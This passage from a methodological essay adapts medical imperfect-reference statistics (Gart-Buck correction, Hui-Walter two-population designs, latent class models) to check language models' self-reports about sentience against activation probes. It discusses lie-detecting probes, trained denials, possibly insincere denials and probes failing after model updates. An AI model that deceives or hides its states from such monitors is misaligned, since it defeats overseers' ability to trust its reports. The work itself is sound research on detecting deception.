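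Within the Qwen family, the average probability of claiming sentience fell from about 0.47 in the smallest model to 0.12 in the largest, and the classifier's figure fell from 0.65 to 0.12. The smallest Llama gave a probability of only 0.35 that humans are conscious, which suggests that small models don't understand the questions. The drop in Qwen therefore doesn't show that small models believe they are sentient and larger ones lose that belief.

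### Correcting for known error rates

John Gart and Alfred Buck published a correction for an imperfect reference standard in 1966, and Maurice Staquet and colleagues published another in 1981. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, show that the two are equivalent. The correction assumes conditional independence and generalises the earlier calculation for a probe with a known false positive rate. It starts from two of the same equations, for the share of prompts on which the self-report is positive and the share on which both measures are:

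P(T+) = π·Se(T) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp(T))

P(T+, R+) = π·Se(T)·Se(R) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp(T))(1 − Sp(R))

In each line, the second term comes from prompts where the state is absent. Multiplying the first line by the probe's false positive rate, 1 − Sp(R), and subtracting it from the second removes those terms:

P(T+, R+) − (1 − Sp(R))·P(T+) = π·Se(T)·(Se(R) + Sp(R) − 1)

The same subtraction for the probe alone gives

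P(R+) − (1 − Sp(R)) = π·(Se(R) + Sp(R) − 1)

Dividing one by the other cancels both the prevalence and the factor in brackets, which statisticians call Youden's index and which is zero for a probe that guesses:

**Se(T) = [P(T+, R+) − (1 − Sp(R))·P(T+)] / [P(R+) − (1 − Sp(R))]**

Starting from the prompts on which the self-report is negative, the same steps give

**Sp(T) = [Se(R)·P(T−) − P(T−, R+)] / [Se(R) − P(R+)]**

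To estimate the self-report's sensitivity, meaning the share of its states that a model reports, a researcher needs to know the probe's specificity (how well it avoids false alarms) but not its sensitivity. Estimating the self-report's specificity instead requires the probe's sensitivity, and not its specificity.

In this invented example, the state is present on 30% of prompts. The self-report has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, and the probe scores 0.85 on both.

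| Self-report (T) | Probe (R) | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1635 |
| yes | no | 0.0865 |
| no | yes | 0.1965 |
| no | no | 0.5535 |

A researcher who took the probe as the truth would put the self-report's sensitivity at 0.1635 / 0.36, or 0.45, and its specificity at 0.5535 / 0.64, or 0.86. The correction recovers the true values:

Se(T) = (0.1635 − 0.15 × 0.25) / (0.36 − 0.15) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.60

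Sp(T) = (0.85 × 0.75 − 0.1965) / (0.85 − 0.36) = 0.441 / 0.49 = 0.90

Corrections in real studies can be as large. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed a study of 261 patients with HIV that compared a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy. Earlier work had estimated the biopsy's sensitivity at 0.74 and its specificity at 0.91. Correcting for the biopsy's errors raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.89.

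The formulas can also give impossible answers. In data on tooth decay where about 5% of teeth had the more serious kind, the corrected sensitivities of two devices were 1.04 and 1.09. The denominator of the first formula is the prevalence multiplied by Youden's index, so it approaches zero when the state is rare. Small errors in the shares or in the assumed rates then have large effects. An impossible value may mean that the assumed rates are wrong or that the two measures share errors, but it can also arise by chance when every assumption holds. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues advise using other methods, such as latent class models, when the prevalence is below 10% or above 90%.

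Kaiser and Enderby's prompt set falls at that extreme. Its 51 questions are nearly the same question reworded, so a model with a settled view would hold the belief on nearly all of them or nearly none. If it never holds the belief, sensitivity can't be estimated. A prompt set for measuring introspective accuracy needs some questions about the model whose answer is yes and others whose answer is no. Kaiser and Enderby's training questions about the model come closer to this because some have the answer yes, such as whether the model can process sequences of variable length.

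### When the error rates are uncertain

Nobody knows a probe's error rates exactly. If each rate could be anything from 0.75 to 0.95, the same invented table gives a range of answers:

| Assumed rate for the probe | Self-report's sensitivity, if this is the probe's specificity | Self-report's specificity, if this is the probe's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
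| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The self-report's specificity falls in a narrow range, from 0.87 to 0.94, but its sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.92, so the model could be missing half its states or reporting nearly all of them. Sensitivity is less certain because the state is absent on most prompts, so a small change in the probe's false positive rate alters a large share of its positives. If the errors are independent, the table rules out a probe specificity below about 0.74, because the formula would then put the self-report's sensitivity above 1.

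*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes on head scans, shows how to report this kind of uncertainty. The researchers repeated the correction over a grid of plausible error rates for the radiologists who served as the reference. They then drew 50,000 pairs of error rates from probability distributions, discarded the pairs that implied negative numbers of patients, and treated the remaining share as a sign of how well the assumed rates fitted the data. A study of self-reports could do the same with a probe's error rates.

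These ranges still assume that the errors are independent. Sherwin (2022), who rederived the formulas in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, considers this assumption reasonable when two tests work by different mechanisms. The assumption is harder to defend for a probe and a self-report, because the model computes its answer from the activations that the probe reads.

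In 2018 Emerson and colleagues proposed a method that gives an upper and a lower bound instead of a single estimate. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, the economist Filip Obradović derives the narrowest bounds possible without assuming anything about how the errors are related. In the invented example, suppose the probe's sensitivity and specificity are both known to be 0.85. The probe gives false positives on 15% of the 70% of prompts without the state, or 10.5% of all prompts. At most, all of these fall among the 16.35% of prompts on which both measures are positive, so the self-report correctly reports the state on at least 5.85% of prompts. Dividing by the prevalence of 30% gives a minimum sensitivity of 19.5%. Sensitivity is highest, at 69.5%, if every double positive is correct and the self-report also catches the 4.5% of prompts on which the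 probe misses the state. The self-report's specificity rises with its sensitivity, from 73% to 94%.

If the probe's rates are also uncertain, between 0.75 and 0.95 as before, the table is compatible with any sensitivity from 0 to 100%.

Obradović argues it is plausible that, in some medical settings, when the reference makes an error, the other test is more likely than not to make the same one. In the invented example, this assumption would lower the maximum sensitivity to 44.5%, which excludes the true value of 60% because the errors there are independent. The assumption needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to probes.

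The bounds can be informative when the reference is good. The maker's study of a rapid coronavirus test implied that the test missed 15.4% of infections, with a laboratory PCR test as the reference. Obradović calculates that if the PCR test finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%.

### From facts to questions about the self

Medical researchers distinguish a test's accuracy on samples prepared in a laboratory from its accuracy on patients. A PCR test almost always detects the coronavirus when the virus is in the sample, but it misses an infected patient if the swab picked up none. A truth classifier's accuracy on labelled facts is like the test's accuracy on laboratory samples. Kaiser and Enderby needed the equivalent of its accuracy on patients for beliefs about sentience, but nobody has labels for those beliefs.

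Levinstein and Herrmann set out the main objections to truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Kaiser and Enderby addressed early probes' failure on negation by training on negated questions, but the contradictory verdicts on Qwen suggest that the problem remains. A wider difficulty is that for uncontroversial facts, the true answer is also the one that most texts give. The two may differ on questions about a model's own sentience, and developers also train models in how to answer these. A classifier that had learned to recognise the standard answer would return "no" to such questions, whatever the model believed.

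*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the same pair, proposes four conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief. It should be accurate where the model can be expected to know the truth, coherent when the wording changes, uniform across subjects, and in use, meaning that it guides what the model says. Kaiser and Enderby argue that their classifiers meet the conditions for accuracy and use, and at least partly meet the others. Their argument for accuracy is strong, but their argument for use is weaker because they never altered the representation to see whether the answers changed. A classifier's stability when a model is told to lie doesn't show that the model relies on that representation. For uniformity, they retrained the classifier on facts about cities, animals and general knowledge. Its average for Qwen's claims to be sentient barely changed,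 from 0.09 to 0.08, but two classifiers trained on different facts could still make the same systematic error.

Other researchers disagree about how far truth probes generalise. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on seven datasets and found that their directions were nearly at right angles, so a probe trained for one task did poorly on others. Training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem, and no weighted combination of directions from other tasks could reproduce the best direction for a new one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found broader generalisation. In capable models, probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of those statements and on short question answering. However, the paper warns that the probes may not measure truth.

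*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such findings. It proposes that a model has some directions that track truth in every domain and others that do so in only one, and that joint training on several domains can recover the general ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalised better than those trained on a single task. Kaiser and Enderby's main training set covers humans, language models and the model itself, which may help generalisation, but questions about bruises and sequence lengths are very different from questions about experience.

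*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether error rates carry over. They trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B using basic science questions and simple questions about the model's identity. Like Kaiser and Enderby, they included examples in which the model had been told to give false answers, so that the probe would not simply follow the model's behaviour. They then replayed an existing conversation about a model's consciousness and applied the probe at each turn. The probe kept separating true from false answers to the general questions, but its classifications reversed on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" By the end of the conversation, it rated the claim to have conscious experience as more factual than the denial.

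A researcher who checked this probe on general facts at the end of the conversation would have found its error rates roughly unchanged and concluded that the correction was still valid. The probe may have stopped tracking belief on this subject, or the model's belief may have changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adopting a role that the conversation suggests. In another test, they used a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, and the probe's classification changed with the speaker. Kaiser and Enderby asked their main questions without any earlier conversation, so the reversal doesn't contradict their results, but it shows that a probe's accuracy on facts can be a poor guide to how it classifies claims about the self.

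A similar problem may have affected an experiment in an appendix to Kaiser and Enderby's own study. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt reported in 2025 that models often claim to have experiences after an exercise in which they focus on their own focus. Suppressing features associated with deception in Llama 3.3 70B also made such claims more likely, which could mean that the usual denials are insincere. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that those features may instead track compliance with training. When they gave Qwen3-32B the same exercise, the classifier's average on negated questions about the model fell from 0.65 to 0.03, as if the model now rejected the idea that it was not conscious. But in two of the three examples they print for Qwen, the classifier also rejected an affirmative question, such as whether there is continuity to the model's conscious experience. Because it rejected both a claim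 and its opposite, the classifier seems more likely to have failed in an unfamiliar context than to have revealed what the model believed.

Cooney and colleagues found median balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65 on trained denials, which correspond to Youden's indices of 0.04 and 0.30. In the worked example, where the index is 0.70, an error of one percentage point in the share of double positives changes the self-report's estimated sensitivity by about 5 points. At the same prevalence, the change would be 11 points with an index of 0.30 and 83 points with an index of 0.04. Training itself seems to cause part of the drop in accuracy from prompted lies to trained denials. The better probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told the model to hide the user's gender, but was less accurate when the model had learned to do so in training. Denials of sentience may be closer to the trained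 behaviour, since models make them without any instruction in the prompt.

The correction shows how much Kaiser and Enderby's conclusion depends on their classifier's sensitivity. The classifier returned a yes on about 9% of the affirmative questions about Qwen3-32B. If it has a sensitivity of 98% and a false positive rate of 2% on such questions, the model believes in its own sentience on about 7% of them. With the same false positive rate, the figure rises to 15% at a sensitivity of 50% and to 88% at a sensitivity of 10%. Because the classifier diverged from the models' answers on fraud and cybersecurity, a sensitivity as low as 10% seems unlikely for trained denials in general, but Kaiser and Enderby had no comparable check for denials of sentience.

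## Two tuberculosis tests in two populations

The correction for a probe's errors requires its error rates, which nobody knows for questions about a model's own states. A second group of cases can make up for not knowing them. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that the results of two fallible tests run on two groups of people are enough to estimate both tests' error rates, if the disease is more common in one group than in the other. The method needs no reference standard, and the prevalence in each group can be unknown.

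The example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Either test is positive if a hard swelling above a fixed size appears on the arm within 48 hours. One group of people tested came from a school district in the southern United States, and the other came from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

| Mantoux test | Tine test | School district | Sanatorium |
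|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 14 | 887 |
| positive | negative | 4 | 31 |
| negative | positive | 9 | 37 |
| negative | negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | | 555 | 1,322 |

From these eight counts, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium had tuberculosis. They estimated the error rates as follows, with standard errors in brackets.

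| Test | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mantoux | 0.7% (0.4) | 3.4% (0.7) |
| Tine | 1.6% (0.6) | 3.1% (0.6) |

They could check the estimated false negative rates against the sanatorium study's results for 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory had confirmed by growing the bacteria. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of these patients and the Tine test missed 3.3%, which agrees well with the estimates. The check is not fully independent, because these patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data. It also does not cover false positives.

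### Six numbers and six unknowns

One table of results from two tests has three free numbers, too few for the five unknowns. A second group supplies three more numbers. If each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the second group adds only one unknown, its prevalence, which makes six numbers for six unknowns. If the error rates could differ between groups, each new group would add three numbers and five unknowns, so no number of groups would be enough.

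The solution is easiest to follow with Youden's index, *J* = Se + Sp − 1, which is the amount by which the presence of the state raises the chance of a positive result. For a self-report T on a prompt set with prevalence π,

P(T+) = (1 − Sp(T)) + π·*J*(T)

and the same holds for the probe R. The covariance of the two measures, P(T+, R+) − P(T+)·P(R+), is the extent to which they are positive together more often than two unrelated measures would be. Under conditional independence, the measures are unrelated among prompts with the same true state, so the whole covariance comes from differences in the state. A yes-or-no state has a variance of π(1 − π), and its presence raises the two chances of a positive by *J*(T) and *J*(R). Therefore

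**covariance = π(1 − π)·*J*(T)·*J*(R)**

Between prompt set 1 and prompt set 2, the share of positive self-reports changes by (π₂ − π₁)·*J*(T), and the share of positive probe results by (π₂ − π₁)·*J*(R). Dividing each set's covariance by the product of these two changes cancels the accuracy of both measures:

*K*₁ = π₁(1 − π₁) / (π₂ − π₁)²

*K*₂ = π₂(1 − π₂) / (π₂ − π₁)²

The analyst can calculate *K*₁ and *K*₂ from the data, which leaves two equations for the two prevalences. Their solution is

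π₂ − π₁ = ± 1 / √(1 + 2(*K*₁ + *K*₂) + (*K*₂ − *K*₁)²)

π₁ + π₂ = 1 − (*K*₂ − *K*₁)(π₂ − π₁)

For the tuberculosis data, *K* is 0.055 in the school district and 0.426 in the sanatorium, so prevalence differs by 0.69 between the two populations. Once the prevalences are known, the error rates can be calculated from the shares of positive results.

### The method on two prompt sets

The invented example from the sentience case had one prompt set, with a prevalence of 30%. The self-report had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, and the probe scored 0.85 on both. Suppose researchers add a second set in which the state is present on 70% of prompts and all four rates are unchanged.

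| Self-report (T) | Probe (R) | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1635 | 0.3615 |
| yes | no | 0.0865 | 0.0885 |
| no | yes | 0.1965 | 0.2785 |
| no | no | 0.5535 | 0.2715 |

The share of positive self-reports rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and the share of positive probe results rises from 0.36 to 0.64. The covariance is 0.0735 in both sets, so *K*₁ and *K*₂ are both 0.0735 / (0.20 × 0.28), or 1.3125. The rest is arithmetic:

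- The gap in prevalence is 1 / √6.25 = 0.40, and the prevalences add up to 1, so they are 0.30 and 0.70.
- *J*(T) is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50, and *J*(R) is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.
- The self-report's false positive rate is 0.25 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.10, so its specificity is 0.90 and its sensitivity is 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60.
- The probe's false positive rate is 0.36 − 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.15, so its specificity is 0.85 and its sensitivity is 0.15 + 0.70 = 0.85.

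The calculation recovers all six values without using a single labelled prompt.

In 1969 Greenberg and Jekel suggested a simpler method that partly corrects for the standard test's errors. It treats the standard test as perfect, but takes the new test's false positive rate only from a group where the disease is rare and its false negative rate only from a group where it is common. For the Tine test, these rates are 1.7% and 3.4%, almost the same as Hui and Walter's estimates. In the invented example, where the prevalences are less extreme, the method gives the self-report a sensitivity of 0.56 and a specificity of 0.86. A researcher who could write one prompt set on which the state is almost always present and another on which it is almost always absent would gain little from Hui and Walter's longer calculation.

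The full method needs a lot of data when the prevalences are close. With 1,000 prompts in each invented set and prevalences of 30% and 70%, the standard error of the self-report's sensitivity is about 3 percentage points. With prevalences of 45% and 55%, it would be about 10 points, and the researchers would need 12 times as many prompts to bring it back to 3.

### Measures at chance and mirror images

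The method also needs both measures to carry some information about the state. If self-reports are at chance, *J*(T) is zero, so the covariance is zero in both sets and the share of positive self-reports does not change between them. *K*₁ and *K*₂ are then zero divided by zero. The researchers could still conclude that the self-reports were uninformative if the probe's share of positives changed between the sets. But they would have only the probe's two shares of positives to estimate its sensitivity, its specificity and both prevalences.

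A measure slightly better than chance is hardly more useful than one at chance. Of the lie-detecting probes that Cooney and colleagues tried on trained denials, the weaker had a Youden's index of 0.04. If it were paired with the invented self-report at a prevalence of 30%, the covariance would be about 0.004. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of that covariance could be as large as 0.007, so the estimates would be mostly noise.

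Even with perfect data, the equations have two solutions, because the gap in prevalence can be positive or negative. The invented tables fit equally well if the prevalences are 70% and 30%, the self-report has a sensitivity of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.40, and the probe has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.15. This second solution describes the same prompts with "present" and "absent" swapped. To choose between the two, Hui and Walter assume that the standard test is better than chance. Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic test evaluation*, advise building this assumption into the model for every test, so that the software cannot switch between solutions.

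This assumption is safe for medical tests, but probes sometimes rank cases backwards. Several truth probes did so when obeying an instruction meant giving a false answer. If a probe and a self-report are both reversed on both prompt sets, the assumption selects the wrong solution, and both measures appear to be good.

### Conditional independence and what the tests detect

Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is harder to defend in their own example, because both tuberculosis tests detect the same skin reaction. A patient whose skin did not react would probably test negative on both. The agreement with the 362 confirmed cases suggests that this dependence did not distort the false negative rates much.

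A related difficulty is that the estimates describe how well the tests detect a hidden condition that would explain why they agree, and this condition may not be tuberculosis itself. Denwood and colleagues give the example of two tests on faeces, one that counts parasite eggs and one that looks for parasite DNA. These tests agree because of adult worms in the gut, so the estimated sensitivities apply to adult worms and not to every stage of infection. To identify the hidden condition, they recommend drawing a diagram of the biological steps from the disease to each test result and finding where the paths to the two tests divide.

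A self-report and a probe may share a cause other than the latent state. If both respond to the tone of a conversation, for example, the method will estimate how accurately each detects the tone. Bertrand, Bénichou and colleagues (2005) compared estimates from Hui and Walter's latent-class reference-free approach with those from standard methods, and concluded that the approach may be more useful for assessing agreement than diagnostic performance.

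### When the probe's error rate changes

The assumption that error rates stay the same in both groups does the most work, since it is what reduces ten unknowns to six. Suppose that it fails in one respect, and the probe's specificity is 0.85 on set 1 but 0.60 on set 2. The self-report has not changed. The table for set 2 becomes 0.369, 0.081, 0.346 and 0.204, in the same order as before, and the method gives these results:

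| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, set 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Prevalence, set 2 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Self-report's sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Self-report's specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probe's sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Probe's specificity | 0.85 in set 1, 0.60 in set 2 | 0.91 |

The probe's estimated specificity is higher than the true value in either set, although the only change was that the probe got worse. The extra false positives raise the share of set 2 that the probe marks positive from 0.64 to 0.715. Because the model allows only the prevalence to change between sets, the estimated gap in prevalence is 0.47 instead of 0.40. The share of positive self-reports still rises by only 0.20, so the self-reports appear to respond less to the state than they do.

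All six estimates are plausible and reproduce both tables exactly. But the model fits six unknowns to six numbers, so no data are left to test the fit, and a larger sample would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

Veterinary researchers often use this method to evaluate tests on herds. In *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard (2005) simulated a test whose sensitivity differed between two populations. They found that the estimated sensitivity was biased towards the test's sensitivity in the population with the higher prevalence, which contains most of the infected animals. They also showed that a smaller difference in prevalence makes the estimates less precise.

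Branscum, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *On the Interpretation of Test Sensitivity in the Two-Test Two-Population Problem*, found that the bias could be worse than that. When one of the tests never gave a false positive, the estimated sensitivity was close to a weighted average of the two true values. When both tests gave some false positives, the estimate was above or below both true values, and the estimates of prevalence and of the other test's specificity were wrong too. The invented example shows the corresponding result when specificity changes instead of sensitivity. The only solution Branscum and colleagues knew of was to use outside information about at least two of the unknowns.

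A third prompt set would allow a partial check, because the researchers would then have nine numbers for seven unknowns. Suppose the state is present on 50% of the prompts in set 3 and the probe's specificity is back at 0.85. Under the mistaken estimates above, the self-reports in set 3 imply a prevalence of 59%, the probe results imply 54%, and the covariance is too large for any prevalence. The researchers would know that some assumption had failed, but not which one.

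Even this check can miss a change in error rates that goes along with prevalence. If the probe's specificity is 0.85, 0.775 and 0.60 in sets with prevalences of 30%, 50% and 70%, the mistaken estimates fit all three tables exactly. Such a pattern could easily occur, because prompts written to bring out a state may also contain more of the language that triggers a probe's false alarms.

### How much probe error rates vary

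The best evidence on probes suggests that a drop in specificity from 0.85 to 0.60 is plausible. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests, using both short prompts and conversations of several turns. They then tested the probes on each length, with one fixed threshold for each probe. The harmless cases in the table below are security questions that resemble attacks. The last row is for a language model prompted to do the same job.

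| Classifier | Harmless cases flagged: short | Harmless cases flagged: several turns | Attacks missed: short | Attacks missed: several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe chosen for further tests | 7% | 11% | 9% | 26% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 11% | 8% | 14% | 63% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 17% | 75% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 20% | 9% | 14% |

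Chance may explain the smaller differences, since there were only about 61 harmless conversations, judging by the figures, but it can't explain the larger ones. The two linear probes differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens, yet in longer conversations one misses most attacks and the other flags most harmless cases.

The chosen attention probe is among the steadier ones, but its error rates still change enough between short prompts and conversations to distort the estimates. Suppose a probe has the chosen probe's short-prompt error rates in set 1 and its conversation error rates in set 2, and is paired with the invented self-report. If the true prevalences were 30% and 70%, Hui and Walter's method would estimate them as 41% and 77%, and would estimate the self-report's false positive rate as 2% instead of 10%.

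A probe can also err in opposite directions on different data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that flag conversations in which a lot is at stake for the user. Their rankings scored above 0.99 on synthetic test cases and 0.916 on average on other datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On social media posts about mental health, the probes raised many false alarms over very short messages such as "What's the schedule?" On a dataset of tool use, they missed many high-stakes cases because the stakes depended on circumstances the prompt did not describe.

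Probes for truth vary even more. On the same scale, the probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model replaces its own answer with the one the user prefers. A probe trained on statements made in the role of a dishonest person scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance.

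Changes this large would at least be visible. If a probe is better than chance on one prompt set and worse than chance on the other, the covariance will have opposite signs in the two sets, which can't happen if the error rates are constant. If the probe falls to chance on one set, the covariance there will be close to zero, and the method will estimate a prevalence close to 0 or 100%. Moderate changes, like those in the invented example, go unnoticed.

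### Thresholds and the choice of prompt sets

Much of this variation comes from the probe's threshold, not its direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tested probes for moral content on stories about dilemmas, which differed in style from the probes' training text. The probes scored a moral text above a neutral one more than 90% of the time, but the thresholds set on the training text no longer suited the stories. The gap was largest for the probes on authority and loyalty.

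Cooney's results fit the same pattern. The probe whose balanced accuracy dropped almost to chance on trained denials still ranked cases fairly well. Its ranking score, which does not depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75.

A fixed threshold can also fail when the model changes but the prompts stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested probes before and after ordinary updates to the models they monitored. The updates changed the false positive rate at the old threshold but barely affected how well the probes ranked cases. Two prompt sets run on different versions of a model may therefore violate the assumption of equal error rates, even if the prompts are closely matched.

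Without labels, there is no good way to choose a new probe threshold for each prompt set. Setting the thresholds so that the probe flags the same share of prompts in both sets would be worse than leaving the threshold unchanged, because the method needs the difference between those shares to estimate the gap in prevalence.

The researchers who studied model updates propose estimating the false positive rate from a trusted collection of harmless prompts. This check caught most of the damaging updates, whereas a check on ranking missed most of them. To apply it to self-reports, a researcher could include in each prompt set some questions about states that the model certainly lacks. If the probe's false positive rate on those questions were typical of the whole set, it would give the probe's specificity in both sets. That would leave only five unknowns to determine from the six numbers, even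 if the specificity differed between the sets. It would be difficult, however, to find such questions that are no easier for the probe than the rest.

Hui and Walter suggest dividing one large population into subgroups, such as men and women or different age groups. The equivalent for a language model would be two sets of questions that match in wording and length but differ in how often the true answer is yes. Comparing ordinary conversations with ones in which a prompt induces the state would give a large gap in prevalence, but the prompt would probably also change the error rates of both measures.

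### Calibrating classifiers from unreliable labels

Machine learning researchers have begun to use this design to deal with unreliable labels. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied it to two classifiers of breast tumours, using a statistical model to divide the cases into two groups by tumour features. For one classifier, the method estimated the two error rates at 0.101 and 0.453 without using the true diagnoses. The actual rates were 0.132 and 0.451.

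Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use the method to check whether a classifier is calibrated. A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. Checking this normally requires true labels, but Hanada and Futami assume only two annotators, both of whom make mistakes. They split the examples by whether the classifier scores them above or below some threshold, and treat the two groups as Hui and Walter's two populations. This works even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as truly positive examples are more common in one group than in the other.

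Once they have estimated each annotator's error rates, they replace every label *A*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, with a corrected value:

*U* = (*A* − false positive rate) / *J*

For an annotator with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 25%, a yes becomes 1.36 and a no becomes −0.07. Neither value is a valid probability, but the corrected labels average 1 over the items that are truly positive and 0 over those that are truly negative, so averages of corrected labels can replace averages of true ones.

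Hanada and Futami simulated that annotator and a more accurate one on 12,000 examples, using a third of them to estimate the error rates. The classifier's probabilities were off by 0.114 on average. Adjusting them to fit the annotators' uncorrected labels reduced the error only to 0.093. The same adjustment with corrected labels reduced it to 0.010, compared with 0.006 for true labels. The conditions were favourable because the annotators' errors were independent and did not vary between the groups, and because splitting the examples at the median score gave the groups very different prevalences, about 16% and 84%.

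None of these conditions was guaranteed in a test on real photographs, each labelled by three people, which used a related method for three or more annotators. Adjusting the classifier to the uncorrected labels made it look better calibrated when measured against those same labels, but worse against the dataset's reference labels. Adjusting it to the corrected labels had the opposite effect. Someone who judged the classifiers by the annotators' uncorrected labels would therefore have chosen the worse one.

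In Hanada and Futami's version of the equal-error condition, an annotator's error rates do not depend on the classifier's score once the true label is fixed. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because people probably make more mistakes on ambiguous pictures, which also tend to get middling scores. They list the condition as a limitation of the method, along with its instability when the two groups have similar prevalences.

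To apply this design to self-reports, a researcher could divide one collection of prompts by the score of a separate classifier, such as one that reads only the text. Dividing them by the probe's own score would not work. If the cutoff were the probe's threshold, the probe would classify every prompt in one group as positive and every prompt in the other as negative, so the covariance between its results and the self-reports would be zero in both groups. At any other cutoff, the probe's error rates would differ between the groups, because prompts with higher scores are more likely to be false positives when the state is absent.

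## Campylobacter tests whose errors are related

Hui and Walter needed a second population because two tests on one population give too few numbers to estimate the error rates. Adding a third test on the same population also gives enough numbers, without assuming that error rates stay the same across populations. But the errors of all three tests must be independent of one another. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, studied five tests for the gut bacterium Campylobacter. Independence was unlikely there because three of the tests worked in much the same way.

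### Five tests and a flawed reference

Campylobacter is the most frequent cause of bacterial gastroenteritis worldwide. Laboratories usually diagnose it by culture, which means spreading a stool sample on a plate and waiting up to three days for colonies. The bacteria are fragile and need a low-oxygen atmosphere, so too long in ordinary air can stop them growing and cause the culture to miss the infection. Culture very rarely gives a false positive, because contamination is almost the only possible cause. Newer tests take between 30 minutes and two hours. A study that treats culture as the truth counts every infection found only by the newer test as a false positive.

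The samples came from 623 patients with gastrointestinal illness at hospitals in Bordeaux and Lyon. Each sample went through culture, a PCR test for the bacterium's DNA, and three immunoenzymatic tests, which use antibodies to detect molecules from the bacterium (antigens). Ridascreen and Premier are laboratory assays, and ImmunoCard is a rapid test that shows a coloured band.

Five yes-or-no results can combine in 32 ways, of which 17 occurred. All five tests were negative for 522 patients and positive for 41. Nearly all the information about differences between the tests therefore came from the remaining 60 patients.

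### Seven numbers and seven unknowns

Three tests are the fewest that can work on one population. They produce eight patterns of results, whose shares add up to 1, so seven are free. The unknowns are the prevalence and two error rates for each test, which also makes seven. Under conditional independence, the share of people positive on all three is

P(+, +, +) = π·Se₁·Se₂·Se₃ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

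and the other patterns have similar formulas. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), by Pepe and Janes, solves these equations exactly and shows which features of the data determine the answer.

The solution uses Youden's index, *J*, and the covariance between tests, as Hui and Walter's method did. The covariance of tests 1 and 2 is π(1 − π)·*J*₁·*J*₂. Multiplying two of the three covariances and dividing by the third leaves only one test's index:

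cov₁₂·cov₁₃ / cov₂₃ = π(1 − π)·*J*₁²

Prevalence comes from a three-way association, *M*. To calculate it, one takes each result's difference from its test's average, multiplies the three differences together for each person, and averages the products. Under independence, *M* equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)·*J*₁·*J*₂·*J*₃, so

**1 / [π(1 − π)] = 4 + *M*² / (cov₁₂·cov₁₃·cov₂₃)**

We can add a second probe to the invented example, which has a prevalence of 30%. This probe has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of the other two measures. The self-report has a covariance of 0.0735 with each probe, the probes have a covariance of 0.1029 with each other, and *M* is 0.0206. The right-hand side is 4.76, so π(1 − π) is 0.21 and the prevalence is 30%. The self-report's *J*² is 0.0525 / 0.21, or 0.25, so *J* is 0.50, which is correct. Its sensitivity and specificity follow from its share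 of positives, as before. Assuming that the measures are better than chance again excludes the mirror-image solution.

With three tests, no numbers are left over to check the assumptions. Four tests give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and five give 31 for eleven. Asselineau's team could use the extra numbers to test whether the errors were independent.

### Two ways to model shared errors

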